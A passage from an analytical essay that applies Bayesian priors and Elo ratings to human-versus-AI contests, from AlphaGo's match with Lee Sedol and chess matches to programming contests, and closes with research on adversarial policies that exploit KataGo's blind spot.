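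In the formula for the density of *p*, this prior is the multiplier alone, with f(*x*) constant, so every skill gap is equally likely, however large. The January forecaster in the previous section had a truncated version of this prior, with all gains up to 1,200 points equally likely.

The physicist Edwin Jaynes gave the best-known argument for this prior in *Prior Probabilities* (1968). He imagines a chemist who finds a jar of an unknown compound and doesn't know whether it dissolves in water. She tries a small sample, and it dissolves. She will now be nearly certain that every other sample from the jar will too. A flat prior gives only a two-thirds chance that the next sample dissolves, and almost no chance that they all do. Jaynes thinks the chemist is right, and that her prior should put far more weight than a flat one on all the samples dissolving or none of them.

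Jaynes derives the exact form of the prior from a definition of complete ignorance. He pictures a large crowd whose members have read different newspapers and hold every sort of opinion about the chance of some event. If they all receive the same new evidence, Bayes's rule multiplies each person's odds by the same Bayes factor. Jaynes argues that if the crowd as a whole is totally confused, the evidence should move individuals but leave the overall spread of opinion unchanged.

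Evidence that doubles everyone's odds raises each person's estimate of the skill gap by 120 Elo points. The only distribution of opinion that keeps the same shape and position after every such shift is Haldane's prior, which is flat across all skill gaps and extends without limit in both directions.

The prior extends without end, so its total probability is infinite and it isn't strictly a probability distribution. Jaynes shows that this problem goes away after at least one success and one failure. If all the results are successes, the probability stays concentrated at *p* = 1.

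This makes the prior far too dogmatic for a Go match. Under the updating formula, a forecaster whose *a* is almost zero gives the loser of the first game almost no chance in the second. After AlphaGo's first win, she would have all but ruled out a win for Lee in any later game, yet he won game four. Values of *a* slightly above zero have nearly the same problem. Beta(0.01,0.01) gives AlphaGo's actual 4–1 win a probability of only 0.6%, and the flat prior makes that result 27 times as likely.

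Jaynes's own reasoning points to a flatter prior for AlphaGo. One success and one failure turn Haldane's prior into the flat one, and he concludes that the flat prior is right for someone who already knows that both outcomes are possible. The chemist doesn't know this, since samples of a pure compound either all dissolve or all fail to. But people who followed Go knew that AlphaGo could lose as well as win, because Fan Hui had beaten the October version in two informal games. A stronger opponent could presumably win some games too, unless the program had since improved so much that no one could beat it.

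A forecaster who takes seriously the possibility that a program will win every future game can give it its own weight in the prior. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, explain that because Laplace's rule assumes a flat prior, it gives this possibility zero probability no matter how many games the program has won. After 100 straight wins, the rule gives only a 50% chance that the program wins the next 101.

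Their remedy comes from the same paper by Haldane, who suggested putting a lump of probability on one exact value and spreading the rest over a range. His example was a plant with twelve pairs of chromosomes. Two genes picked at random have an 11 in 12 chance of being on different chromosomes. If they are, exactly half the offspring should show a new combination of traits. If they are on the same chromosome, the share could be anything up to a half. When 160 out of 400 seedlings show a new combination, the probability that the genes are on different chromosomes falls from 92% to 2.8%. According to Wagenmakers and colleagues, Haldane's paper contains the first computed Bayes factor.

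One version of the two-peaked prior puts half the probability on the flat prior, a quarter on *p* = 0 and a quarter on *p* = 1. With AlphaGo 3–0 up, this prior gives a two-thirds chance that the program always wins and a 6.7% chance that Lee wins game four. AlphaGo's wins have already ruled out *p* = 0, and Lee's win then rules out *p* = 1, so only the flat part of the prior remains. Unlike Haldane's better-known prior, this one lets a forecaster be nearly sure that a program is unbeatable and still change her mind if it loses.

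### Updating on AlphaGo's five games

AlphaGo won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth. The updating formula gives the chance of each result, given the earlier games.

| Prior | AlphaGo wins game 1 | AlphaGo wins game 2 | AlphaGo wins game 3 | Lee wins game 4 | AlphaGo wins game 5 | All five results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be equal | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 3.1% |
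| Beta(1,1) | 50% | 67% | 75% | 20% | 67% | 3.3% |
| Beta(0.5,0.5) | 50% | 75% | 83% | 12.5% | 70% | 2.7% |
| Beta(0.1,0.1) | 50% | 92% | 95% | 3.1% | 74% | 1.0% |

The last column is the product of the other five, which is the chance of this exact sequence. Lee's single win could have come in any of the five games, so multiplying by five gives the chance of a 4–1 score.

The first three games favoured the strongly two-peaked prior over the flat one by 1.75 to 1. Lee's win in the fourth had a probability of 20% under the flat prior and 3.1% under the two-peaked one, so it favoured the flat prior by 6.4 to 1. The fifth game very slightly favoured the two-peaked prior. Over the whole match, the results favoured the flat prior by 3.3 to 1. Someone who thought the two equally plausible beforehand should now give the strongly two-peaked prior a probability of 23%.

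That is some evidence, but not much. If AlphaGo had won all five games, the strongly two-peaked prior would have been favored by 2.5 to 1, so the conclusion depends on a single game. The evidence separating the milder hypotheses is weaker still. The flat prior beats Beta(0.5,0.5) by only 1.2 to 1, and two players known to be equal by less than 1.1 to 1. Five games are therefore nearly useless for telling whether AlphaGo and Lee were evenly matched or the gap could have been almost any size.

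Although AlphaGo won 4–1, the match should also lead both forecasters to give more weight to a small skill gap. With a flat prior, the probability that AlphaGo and Lee were within 200 points of each other rises from 52% to 55%. With Beta(0.1,0.1), the prior of someone who expected an enormous gap, it rises from 10% to 36%. Most of the increase comes from Lee's one win, because a player thousands of points behind would almost never win a game.

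More matches would quickly help distinguish the priors, because Bayes factors from independent results multiply. Five matches that each favoured one prior by 3.3 to 1 would together favour it by nearly 400 to 1.

### Did 4–1 show that AlphaGo was stronger?

*AlphaGo and Laplace (2016)*, a blog post written during the match, made similar calculations. With AlphaGo 2–0 up, it compared three ways of forecasting game three. If the players were evenly matched, AlphaGo would win the first two games a quarter of the time, so its chance of winning the third might still be 50%. The raw record of two wins out of two implies 100%, which the post calls crazy. Laplace's rule gives 75%, which seemed about right. After Lee won game four, the post used the same rule to give AlphaGo a two-thirds chance of winning the last game.

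After game two, one commenter on the forum LessWrong guessed that Lee had about a 5% chance of winning the match, based partly on his use of the clock and the likely blow to his morale. Another commenter tried to check the figure without considering psychology. Lee had to win three games in a row, which would have a 12.5% chance if the players were known to be equally skilled. Laplace's rule gave him a 1/4 chance of winning game three, and the commenter cubed this to get 1.6%.

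A reader spotted the mistake. The rule has to be applied afresh after every game, because a win for Lee would be a reason to think him stronger. If he won game three, his chance in game four would rise to 2/5, and if he won that too, his chance in game five would be 1/2:

1/4 × 2/5 × 1/2 = 1/20

Updating after each game gives 5%, three times the first figure and the same as the guess. The commenter had considered doing this and rejected it, but accepted the correction. The update is needed because Laplace's 1/4 is an average over many possible win probabilities, and Lee wins game three mostly in the cases where his true chance was higher.

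He also tried a prior that favoured win probabilities near the middle, since he thought most people had expected a close match, and got a 7.1% chance of Lee coming back from 2–0 down. Two-peaked priors lower that chance instead, to 3.1% with Beta(0.5,0.5) and 0.8% with Beta(0.1,0.1). These answers differ by as much as a factor of nine because two games are too few to outweigh the choice of prior.

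A week after the match, Simon Lucas wrote to a computer Go mailing list that a colleague from outside the field had asked whether AlphaGo's 4–1 win was statistically significant. The colleague suggested that Lee might have won 4–1 in another week. Lucas conceded that a simple test against a fair coin wouldn't show much, but he and most others believed that AlphaGo really was the better player. He asked for good arguments to support this.

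The colleague was right by the usual standard of statistical significance. A fair coin gives four or more heads in five tosses 19% of the time, far above the 5% threshold that researchers normally use. Even a 5–0 win misses that threshold if we count lopsided results in either direction, because a fair coin gives five heads or five tails 6.25% of the time. No five-game match can reach significance on this two-sided test, so failing to reach it is hardly informative.

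The Bayesian calculation answers the question that Lucas actually cared about. With a flat prior, the posterior after four wins and one loss is proportional to *p*⁴(1 − *p*). AlphaGo is the stronger player if *p* is above 1/2, and the share of the posterior above that point is:

P(AlphaGo stronger) = 1 − 7/64 = 57/64

That is 89%. The two-peaked priors give nearly the same answer, 91% for Beta(0.5,0.5) and 93% for Beta(0.1,0.1). So after the match, there was still about a one-in-ten chance that Lee was the better player. We can also use the flat prior to answer the colleague. If the same two players met again for five games, Lee would win 4–1 about 5% of the time and win the match by any score about 20% of the time.

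Lucas himself argued that a game of Go is nothing like a coin toss, because hundreds of separate moves decide it. Several people on the list agreed, and one pointed out that top professionals such as Michael Redmond had examined every move, which gives far more than five pieces of evidence. Another was less convinced. He replied that AlphaGo wouldn't have won 4–1 if any of its moves had been obviously weak, so a bad move in five games is roughly as informative as a loss in five games.

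The moves must provide some evidence of skill beyond the match score, since an expert can tell a narrow win from a crushing one. But moves within a game depend on each other, so hundreds of moves provide much less evidence than hundreds of games. The human judges might also have been weaker than the program, and AlphaGo didn't try to win by a large margin.

### What the calculations assume

All these numbers come from a model that makes three questionable assumptions: the games are independent, AlphaGo's win probability never changes during the match, and skill is a single quantity.

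If the games are not independent, five of them provide less evidence than the formulas imply. A player who loses confidence after one defeat may lose the next game because of it, so the second defeat adds little evidence about his skill. In remarks that Scientific American published after his own match against AlphaGo, Fan Hui said that people get tired and sometimes want too badly to win, while the program was "very strong and stable" and seemed like a wall. The assumption of a constant win probability therefore fits AlphaGo's play better than Lee's.

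People also adapt. Fan fought more after the first game, though he lost anyway. The order of the results doesn't matter in the model, so Lee's win in game four counts the same as a win in game one would. But if Lee was learning how to play against AlphaGo, a late win is a sign that the program's advantage was shrinking, and his chance of winning game five was higher than the figure in the table.

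Lee also played game four under different circumstances. He had already lost the match, but Google had announced that the players would complete all five games whatever the score. He may have been more relaxed, or more willing to take risks. Since that game supplies almost all the evidence against the strongly two-peaked prior, the 3.3 to 1 figure depends on assuming that it was like the others.

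The Elo formula depends on the last assumption because it predicts a result from one number per player. Lee could also have won because AlphaGo had an exploitable flaw. The program might then be far above human level in most positions and still lose to someone who steered it into a position that exposed the flaw, so his win would be poor evidence that the two were close in skill. The beta priors can't represent this possibility, because under them every loss is evidence that the program is weaker overall.

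## What the record of contests between people and machines shows

AlphaGo's five games against Lee were too few to show whether a close match had been likely. But other programs have played top human players at chess, poker and computer games. If AI is rarely close to human level, most of those contests should have been one-sided.

To count the close ones we need a cut-off, and the edge of the near-even range, where the stronger side expects 76% of the points, is a natural choice. A match counts as close if neither side took more than that, and as a decisive machine win if a machine took more than that from a world-class opponent. Reversing the Elo formula turns the machine's share of the points, *s*, into an estimated skill gap:

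d = 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s))

A 4–2 win gives *s* = 2/3 and a lead of 120 points, which counts as close. AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee gives a lead of 241 points, just past the cut-off.

The table gives the machine's score first. The last column shows how long it took for a machine to win decisively at each game. Poker is scored in chips, so a decisive win in poker means a lead too large to be due to luck.

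| Contest | Date | Score | Who set the date | Time until a decisive machine win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: Deep Blue v Garry Kasparov | February 1996 | 2–4 | IBM and Kasparov | 9 years 4 months |
| Chess: Deep Blue v Kasparov | May 1997 | 3.5–2.5 | IBM and Kasparov | 8 years 1 month |
| Chess: Deep Fritz v Vladimir Kramnik | October 2002 | 4–4 | Organisers and players | 2 years 8 months |
| Chess: Deep Junior v Kasparov | January 2003 | 3–3 | Organisers and players | 2 years 5 months |
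| Chess: X3D Fritz v Kasparov | November 2003 | 2–2 | Organisers and players | 1 year 7 months |
| Chess: Hydra v Michael Adams | June 2005 | 5.5–0.5 | Organisers and players | Decisive |
| Chess: Deep Fritz v Kramnik | November 2006 | 4–2 | Organisers and players | Already reached in 2005 |
| Poker: Claudico v four professionals | April–May 2015 | About $730,000 in chips behind | Carnegie Mellon University | 1 year 8 months |
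| Poker: Libratus v four professionals | January 2017 | About $1.8 million in chips ahead | Carnegie Mellon University | Decisive |
| Go: AlphaGo Master v professionals online | New Year 2017 | 60–0 | DeepMind | Decisive |
| Go: AlphaGo v Ke Jie | May 2017 | 3–0 | DeepMind and its Chinese hosts | Decisive |
| Dota 2: OpenAI Five v two teams | August 2018 | 0–2 | Annual world championship | 8 months |
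| Dota 2: OpenAI Five v OG | April 2019 | 2–0 | OpenAI | Decisive |
| StarCraft II: AlphaStar v MaNa | December 2018 | 5–0 | DeepMind | Decisive, though MaNa was not the best player |
| StarCraft II: AlphaStar v MaNa, live | January 2019 | 0–1 | DeepMind | No later match against the best |
| StarCraft II: AlphaStar on the public ladder | By October 2019 | Above 99.8% of players | DeepMind | No later match against the best |

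### Why chess stayed close for a decade

For a long time, chess computers had no chance against the world's best players. Kasparov played 32 computers at once in Hamburg in 1985 and won every game. In 1989 he beat Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, 2–0. Deep Blue won its first game against him in February 1996 but lost the match.

According to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, a report on the rematch, Kasparov seemed to get stronger during the 1996 match as he found the program's weaknesses, and people expected his dominance to grow if the two played on. But IBM improved the program too. It added better endgame databases and a more powerful way of evaluating positions, and hired more grandmasters as advisers, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*. Deep Blue won the rematch fifteen months later by a single point. If Kasparov had won the last game instead of losing it, he would have won the match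 3.5–2.5, and Deep Blue's estimated lead of 58 rating points would have been a deficit of 58.

Chess matches between people and machines stayed close for years after that. Three matches in 2002 and 2003 were drawn, and in the last major match, at the end of 2006, Deep Fritz beat the world champion Kramnik 4–2. Taken at face value, the scores imply that the best machine challenger was 120 Elo points behind in early 1996 and 120 points ahead almost eleven years later. At the rate chess programs have historically improved, crossing the whole near-even range should take only eight or nine years.

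A change of hardware probably explains part of the delay. Deep Blue was a supercomputer that evaluated 200 million positions a second. Deep Fritz, running on an ordinary computer in 2006, evaluated eight million, which is about 4.6 doublings fewer. At 30 to 60 Elo points per doubling, Deep Blue's speed would have added 140 to 280 points, putting Deep Fritz 260 to 400 points ahead of its human opponent. This estimate is rough because positions examined by different programs aren't equivalent, but the result of the 2005 match supports it. Hydra, which also calculated 200 million positions a second according to ChessBase's *GM Arno Nickel* (2005), won five games and drew one against Adams, the world's number seven.

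Playing conditions also mattered. In 2002 Kramnik had months to practise against a copy of the program, which its makers could not change in the meantime. He could also adjourn a long game overnight and analyse it with his copy. Adams had no such help. In ChessBase's *Adams vs Hydra* (2005), the grandmaster John Nunn explains that Hydra was a machine rather than a program, so there was no copy to give him. The chess writer Mig Greengard adds that Adams played normal chess without apparent special preparation. Kramnik would probably have scored worse than 4–4 under Adams's conditions, and Adams might have done better under Kramnik's.

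The 5.5–0.5 score would put Hydra 417 points ahead of Adams, but six games are too few to support such a precise figure. The chess statistician Jeff Sonas points out, also in ChessBase, that the usual calculation would give Hydra the same performance rating for scoring 55 points out of 60. His own method, which allows for the number of games, gives Hydra a performance rating of about 2,850, against 2,806 for Deep Blue in 1997. The flat prior also reduces Hydra's lead, to 255 points. Counting the draw as half a win, it gives Hydra an expected score of (5.5 + 1)/(6 + 2), or 81%, in the next game.

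Draws can also make a chess match look closer than it was. Deep Fritz beat Kramnik twice in 2006, drew four games and lost none, yet that score puts it only 120 rating points ahead. But in the decade's six close matches, the two sides look about equal even if draws are ignored. The players drew 19 of the 36 games, and the machines won nine of the others and lost eight.

### Faster passages in Go, poker and Dota 2

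Around New Year 2017, AlphaGo Master played 60 fast games online against leading professionals, who didn't know what they were facing, and won them all. A player with a 95% chance of winning each game would win all 60 only about one time in twenty, so Master was very probably more than 500 Elo points ahead of its opponents at that speed. The 3–0 win over Ke Jie in May is much weaker evidence by itself, because if two equal players play three games, one of them will win all three a quarter of the time.

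These matches give only an upper limit on how long AlphaGo and the best human players were closely matched. AlphaGo was clearly weaker than Lee in October 2015 and far stronger than everyone by January 2017, so that period lasted at most fifteen months. DeepMind's ratings suggest it lasted three or four months.

The best Go players now need a handicap against top programs. In July 2026 the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat the program KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026). Before the match, he said that winning an even game was currently impossible. He lost the first game even with the handicap, which by one computer estimate gave him a 99% chance of winning at the start of the third.

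Handicap matches are a good way to measure a large gap in skill, because they can be close when an even match would be one-sided. After Hydra's win, the computer chess expert David Levy recommended giving the human one extra pawn, then two as programs improved. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon beat the program Komodo 5–1 when it played without one of its knights. Komodo's advantage over him was therefore worth less than a knight, though he would have had little chance in an even match.

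Carnegie Mellon University built both poker programs in the table, and both played two-player no-limit Texas hold 'em. Claudico lost about nine big blinds per hundred hands over 80,000 hands. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand.) The university called this a statistical tie because luck could produce such a difference even over so many hands. The match therefore didn't show which side was better, which is different from showing that they were equal. Twenty months later, Libratus won about fifteen big blinds per hundred hands over 120,000 hands, a margin very unlikely to be due to luck.

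OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a computer game between two teams of five characters. It lost two exhibition games at the 2018 world championship, then beat the reigning champions, OG, 2–0 eight months later. Both events used only a fraction of the game's characters. Two games are also weak evidence of which side is better, since one side would win both half the time even if the teams were equal. OpenAI then let the public play against the program for several days, and the program won over 99% of more than 7,000 games. Most of those opponents were much weaker than OG, so the public games show that the program was reliable but not how far ahead of the champions it was.

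### Did AlphaStar stall?

AlphaStar is the only program in the table that might have plateaued near human level. A month after the 5–0 win over MaNa, a new version with a restricted view of the map lost a live game to him. By October 2019, with tighter limits on its speed as well, AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster, the top league on the public ladder. DeepMind then ended the project without arranging a full match against the world's best player.

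Over these ten months, DeepMind made the task harder by allowing the program fewer actions and restricting its view. A program that plays equally well under those limits has improved, even if its results against people show no clear progress.

When a project ends, its record can wrongly suggest that progress had stalled. AlphaGo kept improving at about the same pace for another ten months after its 4–1 win over a champion in Seoul. If DeepMind had stopped work after that match, the record would contain only that win, and people might reasonably suspect that Go programs had levelled off just above the best humans.

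DeepMind would have had to keep increasing AlphaStar's training under the same limits, and measure each version against the same opponents, to find out whether its skill had levelled off. Steadily smaller gains would have indicated a plateau. DeepMind stopped investing in the program, so the result from October 2019 is hardly evidence for or against a plateau.

### Olympiads and programming contests

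Olympiads and programming contests have an advantage over these matches because the organisers hold them every year, on a date that no AI company picks to suit its own progress. A system that improved as fast as AlphaGo, and so spent 3.4 months in the near-even range, would have a 28% chance of being in that range on the day of an annual contest. A system that improved at the pace of chess programs would be in that range for about eight annual contests in a row.

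At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), school students try to solve six problems worth seven points each. *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a Google system solved four of the six in 2024, enough for a silver medal, but took two to three days. In 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42, according to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026). That was exactly the threshold for a gold medal, and five students earned perfect scores.

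In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (known in English as RedNote), each announced a perfect score of 42 on the olympiad. These are company claims, but Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) reports that both companies submitted their answers to the olympiad's own graders. The perfect scores reported for four other models have weaker support, because an investor, Deedy Das, tested the models himself and AI agents marked the answers.

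Even if the score of 42 were confirmed, it wouldn't show that AI had passed the best contestants, because seven of the 666 students also scored 42. Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) rightly concludes that the result is no basis for saying AI outperformed all humans. The contestants are also under 20, so the best of them are not the best mathematicians alive.

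A perfect score is equally weak evidence of how far above people a system might be. A system with a 61% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, would solve all six about one time in twenty. A system that could solve far harder problems would get the same 42 points.

At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), OpenAI's system solved all twelve problems. The best human team, from St. Petersburg, solved eleven, according to the final scoreboard from ICPC (2025). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), the language model GPT-5 solved eleven of the system's twelve, and a second, experimental model needed nine submissions to solve the last one.

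OpenAI's systems moved quickly through much of the field at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The company's 2024 entry scored at the 49th percentile and just missed a bronze medal. A year later, another OpenAI system would have placed sixth among 330 contestants.

The closest recent contest at the top level was the 2025 final of the AtCoder World Tour, an annual programming competition in Japan. In its heuristic division, contestants write programs that find the best solution they can to a problem too hard to solve exactly. During the ten-hour final, OpenAI's model led early, fell behind, caught up and then lost to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. His score was about 9.5% higher, according to GovTech's *Can Humans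 Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions*. That margin can't be converted to Elo points because the scoring scale was specific to that problem, but the model beat eleven of the twelve finalists.

Five months later a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI won a four-hour AtCoder heuristic contest. Sakana AI's *First AI Agent to Win a Competitive Optimization Programming Contest* says the system outperformed 804 people at a computing cost of $1,300. CNews' *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026) reports that its rating would have put it only 66th among active users, and that it had finished between 8th and 53rd in earlier contests. The system seems to be well within the range of strong human competitors and to have done unusually well in this contest.

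By the next world final, in July 2026, people were no longer close to OpenAI's system. The organisers picked a heuristic problem meant to favour humans, but the system won easily, as Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports. Psyho guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match its score. In the algorithm division, where solutions must be exact, the system scored 8,300 points and the best human 4,300. The point values on AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) add up to 8,300, so the system got the maximum score.

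The system's solving times show its limits better than its score does. It usually solved every problem from earlier contests in under an hour, but it needed about three hours for the fourth problem here and longer for the fifth. One human finalist also solved the fourth problem. An OpenAI researcher said that six months earlier the company's systems couldn't have solved most of the set. One finalist, ranked second in the world tour, has the motto "Lose gracefully to LLMs" (large language models) on his AtCoder (2026) profile, which suggests he expected the outcome.

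### How the choice of contests distorts the record

Developers can test a program in private and announce the result only if they like it. DeepMind played Fan Hui and MaNa in private and published the scores weeks or months later. It also revealed that Master was AlphaGo only after the games. If one of these programs had lost badly, the public might never have known. Developers can also skip contests they expect to lose. OpenAI entered only the heuristic division at AtCoder in 2025 because its models weren't yet good enough for the algorithm division, according to Understanding AI. The missing results are mostly clear human wins, but probably include some narrow ones.

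Sponsors and organisers have an incentive to stage contests that either side might win, because these attract more interest. IBM reportedly valued the publicity from Deep Blue's 1996 match against Garry Kasparov at more than $250 million. A match between Kasparov and a chess program of 1985 would have earned it far less. Machines that have clearly passed people also make poor opponents, and developers often retire them. IBM refused Kasparov another match and dismantled Deep Blue, and DeepMind withdrew AlphaGo from competition after its games against Ke Jie. The record therefore lacks the large machine leads that would have followed, and close results make up too much of it.

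Organisers can keep a contest close by choosing stronger people as the machines improve. The Aegon tournaments in The Hague matched equal numbers of humans and chess computers every year from 1986 to 1997. The early tournaments had mostly local players and specialists in beating computers, while the later ones included masters and grandmasters. The computers' share of the points rose only from 44% in 1990 to 50.5% in 1997, which someone who looked only at the scores could mistake for a plateau.

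Nobody knows how many results are missing in each direction, so we can't correct the record for these biases. Raw counts are therefore unreliable estimates of how often AI is near human level at a random moment.

### How often the contests were close

Six of the seven chess matches in the table were close. Of the eight matches in other games, only Claudico's was arguably close. That count adds AlphaGo's match against Lee and leaves out AlphaStar's single live game and its ladder result. The fifteen matches aren't independent tests, because they cover only five games and several involve successive versions of the same program.

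The difference between chess and Go is still too large to explain by a few lucky games, and is what we should expect if programs improved slowly in chess and quickly in Go. Someone who strongly expected lopsided results in both games would have forecast Go well but been surprised by chess for ten years. A better forecast starts with how fast programs are improving at the particular game and how they did in their last contest. For example, another close chess match was likely after the tied matches of 2003, but the narrow human win at AtCoder in 2025 was a poor reason to expect another in 2026.

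The record contains little evidence that AI progress stalls at the level of the best people. Chess, Go and poker programs all went on to win decisively when developers kept working on them, and so did OpenAI's systems in Dota 2 and at AtCoder. But these contests have clear rules and quick feedback, and developers whose program got stuck just below the champions would have had little reason to challenge them, so such cases may be missing from the record.

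## Programs above human level that people can still beat

Lee Sedol's one win against AlphaGo, in game four, is evidence of a small skill gap if AlphaGo lost the way even a clearly stronger player sometimes does. If Lee found an exploitable flaw instead, his win is little evidence of the gap's size.

### The fourth game

AlphaGo chose its moves with two neural networks and a search. One network had learned from human games which moves people tend to play, and suggested moves to examine. The other estimated the chance of winning from a given position. The search looked many moves ahead, mostly following the suggestions that seemed promising.

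AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of game four, according to Google. Lee then played move 78, which AlphaGo's network had estimated a human would play only one time in 10,000. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, says in IEEE Spectrum's *AlphaGo Wins Final Game In Match Against Champion Go Player* that the program had to start replanning at that point. Its reply, move 79, was a mistake. WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reports that AlphaGo still put its chance of winning at about 70% after this mistake, and that the estimate fell sharply only at move 87. AlphaGo never recovered and resigned after 180 moves.

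The unlikelihood of Lee's move 78 doesn't fully explain AlphaGo's error. AlphaGo's own move 37 in game two also had a one in 10,000 chance of being a human's choice, as Google notes, yet the search found it. AlphaGo had plenty of time left when Lee played move 78. A person would have studied such a strange move for longer, but Silver said the program had only a simple way of managing its clock. He and his colleagues rejected another explanation, that AlphaGo had played carelessly because it chooses a safe one-point win over a riskier large one.

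AlphaGo could probably still have won the game after Lee Sedol's move 78. The game-review service AI Sensei analyzed the game with KataGo, a later Go program, and reported in *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) that KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but it suggests that Lee won because AlphaGo answered badly.

The news site beSUCCESS quotes a more general explanation that Silver gave after the game. He said that AlphaGo improves by playing against itself, so it is hard to know where it has "holes in its knowledge", and a strong player might lead it into one.

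### Buggy, or only somewhat stronger?

Before game four, Yudkowsky compared people who thought they could spot AlphaGo's mistakes to people who think they can see an exploitable pattern in share prices. Then AlphaGo made a mistake that commentators could see. Yudkowsky concluded that the program was probably "superhuman with bugs". He thought that most of its stupid-looking moves were too clever for people to understand, but that a few really were stupid.

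He also suggested that there is a "Kasparov Window", in which a program is partly superhuman but still flawed enough for a person to understand its weaknesses and sometimes win. He believed chess programs had left the window years earlier, but admitted the window may be wider than he had thought. This possibility matters more for forecasts than his diagnosis of AlphaGo, because it concerns how long programs in general stay beatable.

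A critic replied online that the loss meant AlphaGo was somewhat better than Lee, but not a lot. He saw no bug, because the algorithm almost certainly did what its makers intended. He said Lee had played better and reached a winning position, and that this kind of algorithm plays badly when it is losing. His definition of a bug is too narrow, since a program can run exactly as written while its networks have learned something false. But his main claim fits the score as well as Yudkowsky's does.

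Suppose that AlphaGo had no special flaw and was 240 Elo points ahead of Lee. Its win probability in each game would be 0.8. Now suppose that it was so far ahead that it would win every ordinary game, but that a flaw cost it one game in five. Its win probability would again be 0.8. In both cases:

P(4–1 win for AlphaGo) = 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.41

The Bayes factor between the two explanations is therefore 1. It would be 1 for any other score too, so a longer match wouldn't help distinguish them, as long as the flaw kept causing a loss in one game in five.

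More generally, let *f* be the share of games in which the opponent exploits the flaw and wins, and let *p*₀ be the program's win probability in all other games. Then:

p = (1 − f) × p₀

With *f* at 0.2, the program can't win more than 80% of its games against this opponent, however strong it becomes. If its lead in ordinary play grew from 500 Elo points to 2,000, its overall win probability would rise only from 76% to 80%. The Elo formula converts those probabilities into leads of 198 and 241 points, so a 1,500-point improvement would look like one of 43 points. Someone who saw only these games might conclude that the program had stalled a little above human level.

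### What could separate the two explanations

Handicap games would help show whether a program has a small lead over a human player, or a much larger lead and a flaw. A player 240 rating points behind should be able to hold his own with a modest handicap, but a program with the much larger lead would still win most of the games in which its opponent didn't trigger the flaw. All five games in Seoul were played without a handicap, so they don't provide this evidence.

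Games against other programs could also reveal a lead that the flaw hides, because those programs may never reach the positions that trigger the flaw. DeepMind's ratings, which rely heavily on such games, put the March version of AlphaGo only 139 to 224 points ahead of Lee. That small lead supports the critic, although the ratings may not apply well to people.

If Lee had found a flaw, he or another player should have been able to exploit it again. One official commentator thought AlphaGo made a similar mistake at move 48 of game five, but AlphaGo won that game. DeepMind didn't release the program, so other players couldn't try to repeat Lee's success.

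Finally, an ordinary weakness should fade as a program improves, while a specific flaw can survive until somebody fixes it. Aja Huang of DeepMind said in June 2016 that the team had fixed the weakness from game four. AlphaGo Master's 60 straight wins are consistent with that claim. If the program had still lost one game in five because of a flaw, its chance of winning all 60 would have been about one in 650,000. But the wins don't rule out a flaw that nobody had yet found.

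For the AlphaGo of March 2016, the evidence slightly favours the critic. The two views also overlap, because a program rated 200 points above its opponent will still lose some games, and it may lose most of them in one kind of position it misjudges. Six years later, KataGo provided much better evidence that a program can be "superhuman with bugs".

### A bad player that beats KataGo

KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learned by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, called an adversary, only to beat KataGo. The adversary played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network for its response to any position, but it had no access to the network's weights.

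The first adversary won on a technicality by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. After the researchers added one fixed rule about when KataGo may pass, the adversary lost all 1,000 of its test games. They then trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it exploited a much more serious flaw.

In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures it by filling every empty point next to it. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then captures it. In a typical loss, KataGo puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses one move before the capture, too late to save the group.

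The adversary won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo's search made 4,096 visits per move (a visit is one step of the search, which usually adds a new position). Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at that setting. More search lowered the adversary's win rate, but only to 82% of 50 games at a million visits per move and 72% of 50 games at ten million, which takes over an hour per move even on expensive home hardware.

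Yet the adversary is a very weak Go player, and human amateurs beat it. No set of Elo ratings can represent these results, because they form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A 97% win rate implies that the adversary is about 620 points stronger than KataGo, but KataGo is stronger than the best professionals, who are stronger than amateurs, who are stronger than the adversary.

People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then, without any help from a computer, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, an advantage that would let a human professional beat any opponent practically every time. Other people have since used the ring attack against four more strong programs, including ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its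 games against four of the world's top 30 professionals.

Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the flaw before they did. So years of strong results against people who aren't looking for a particular weakness are poor evidence that a program has none.

The LessWrong post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* argues from these human wins that no existing Go program is superhuman. That is right if "superhuman" means that no person can beat the program. But KataGo beats professionals who play it in the normal way, so it seems reasonable to say that it is better than people at those games.

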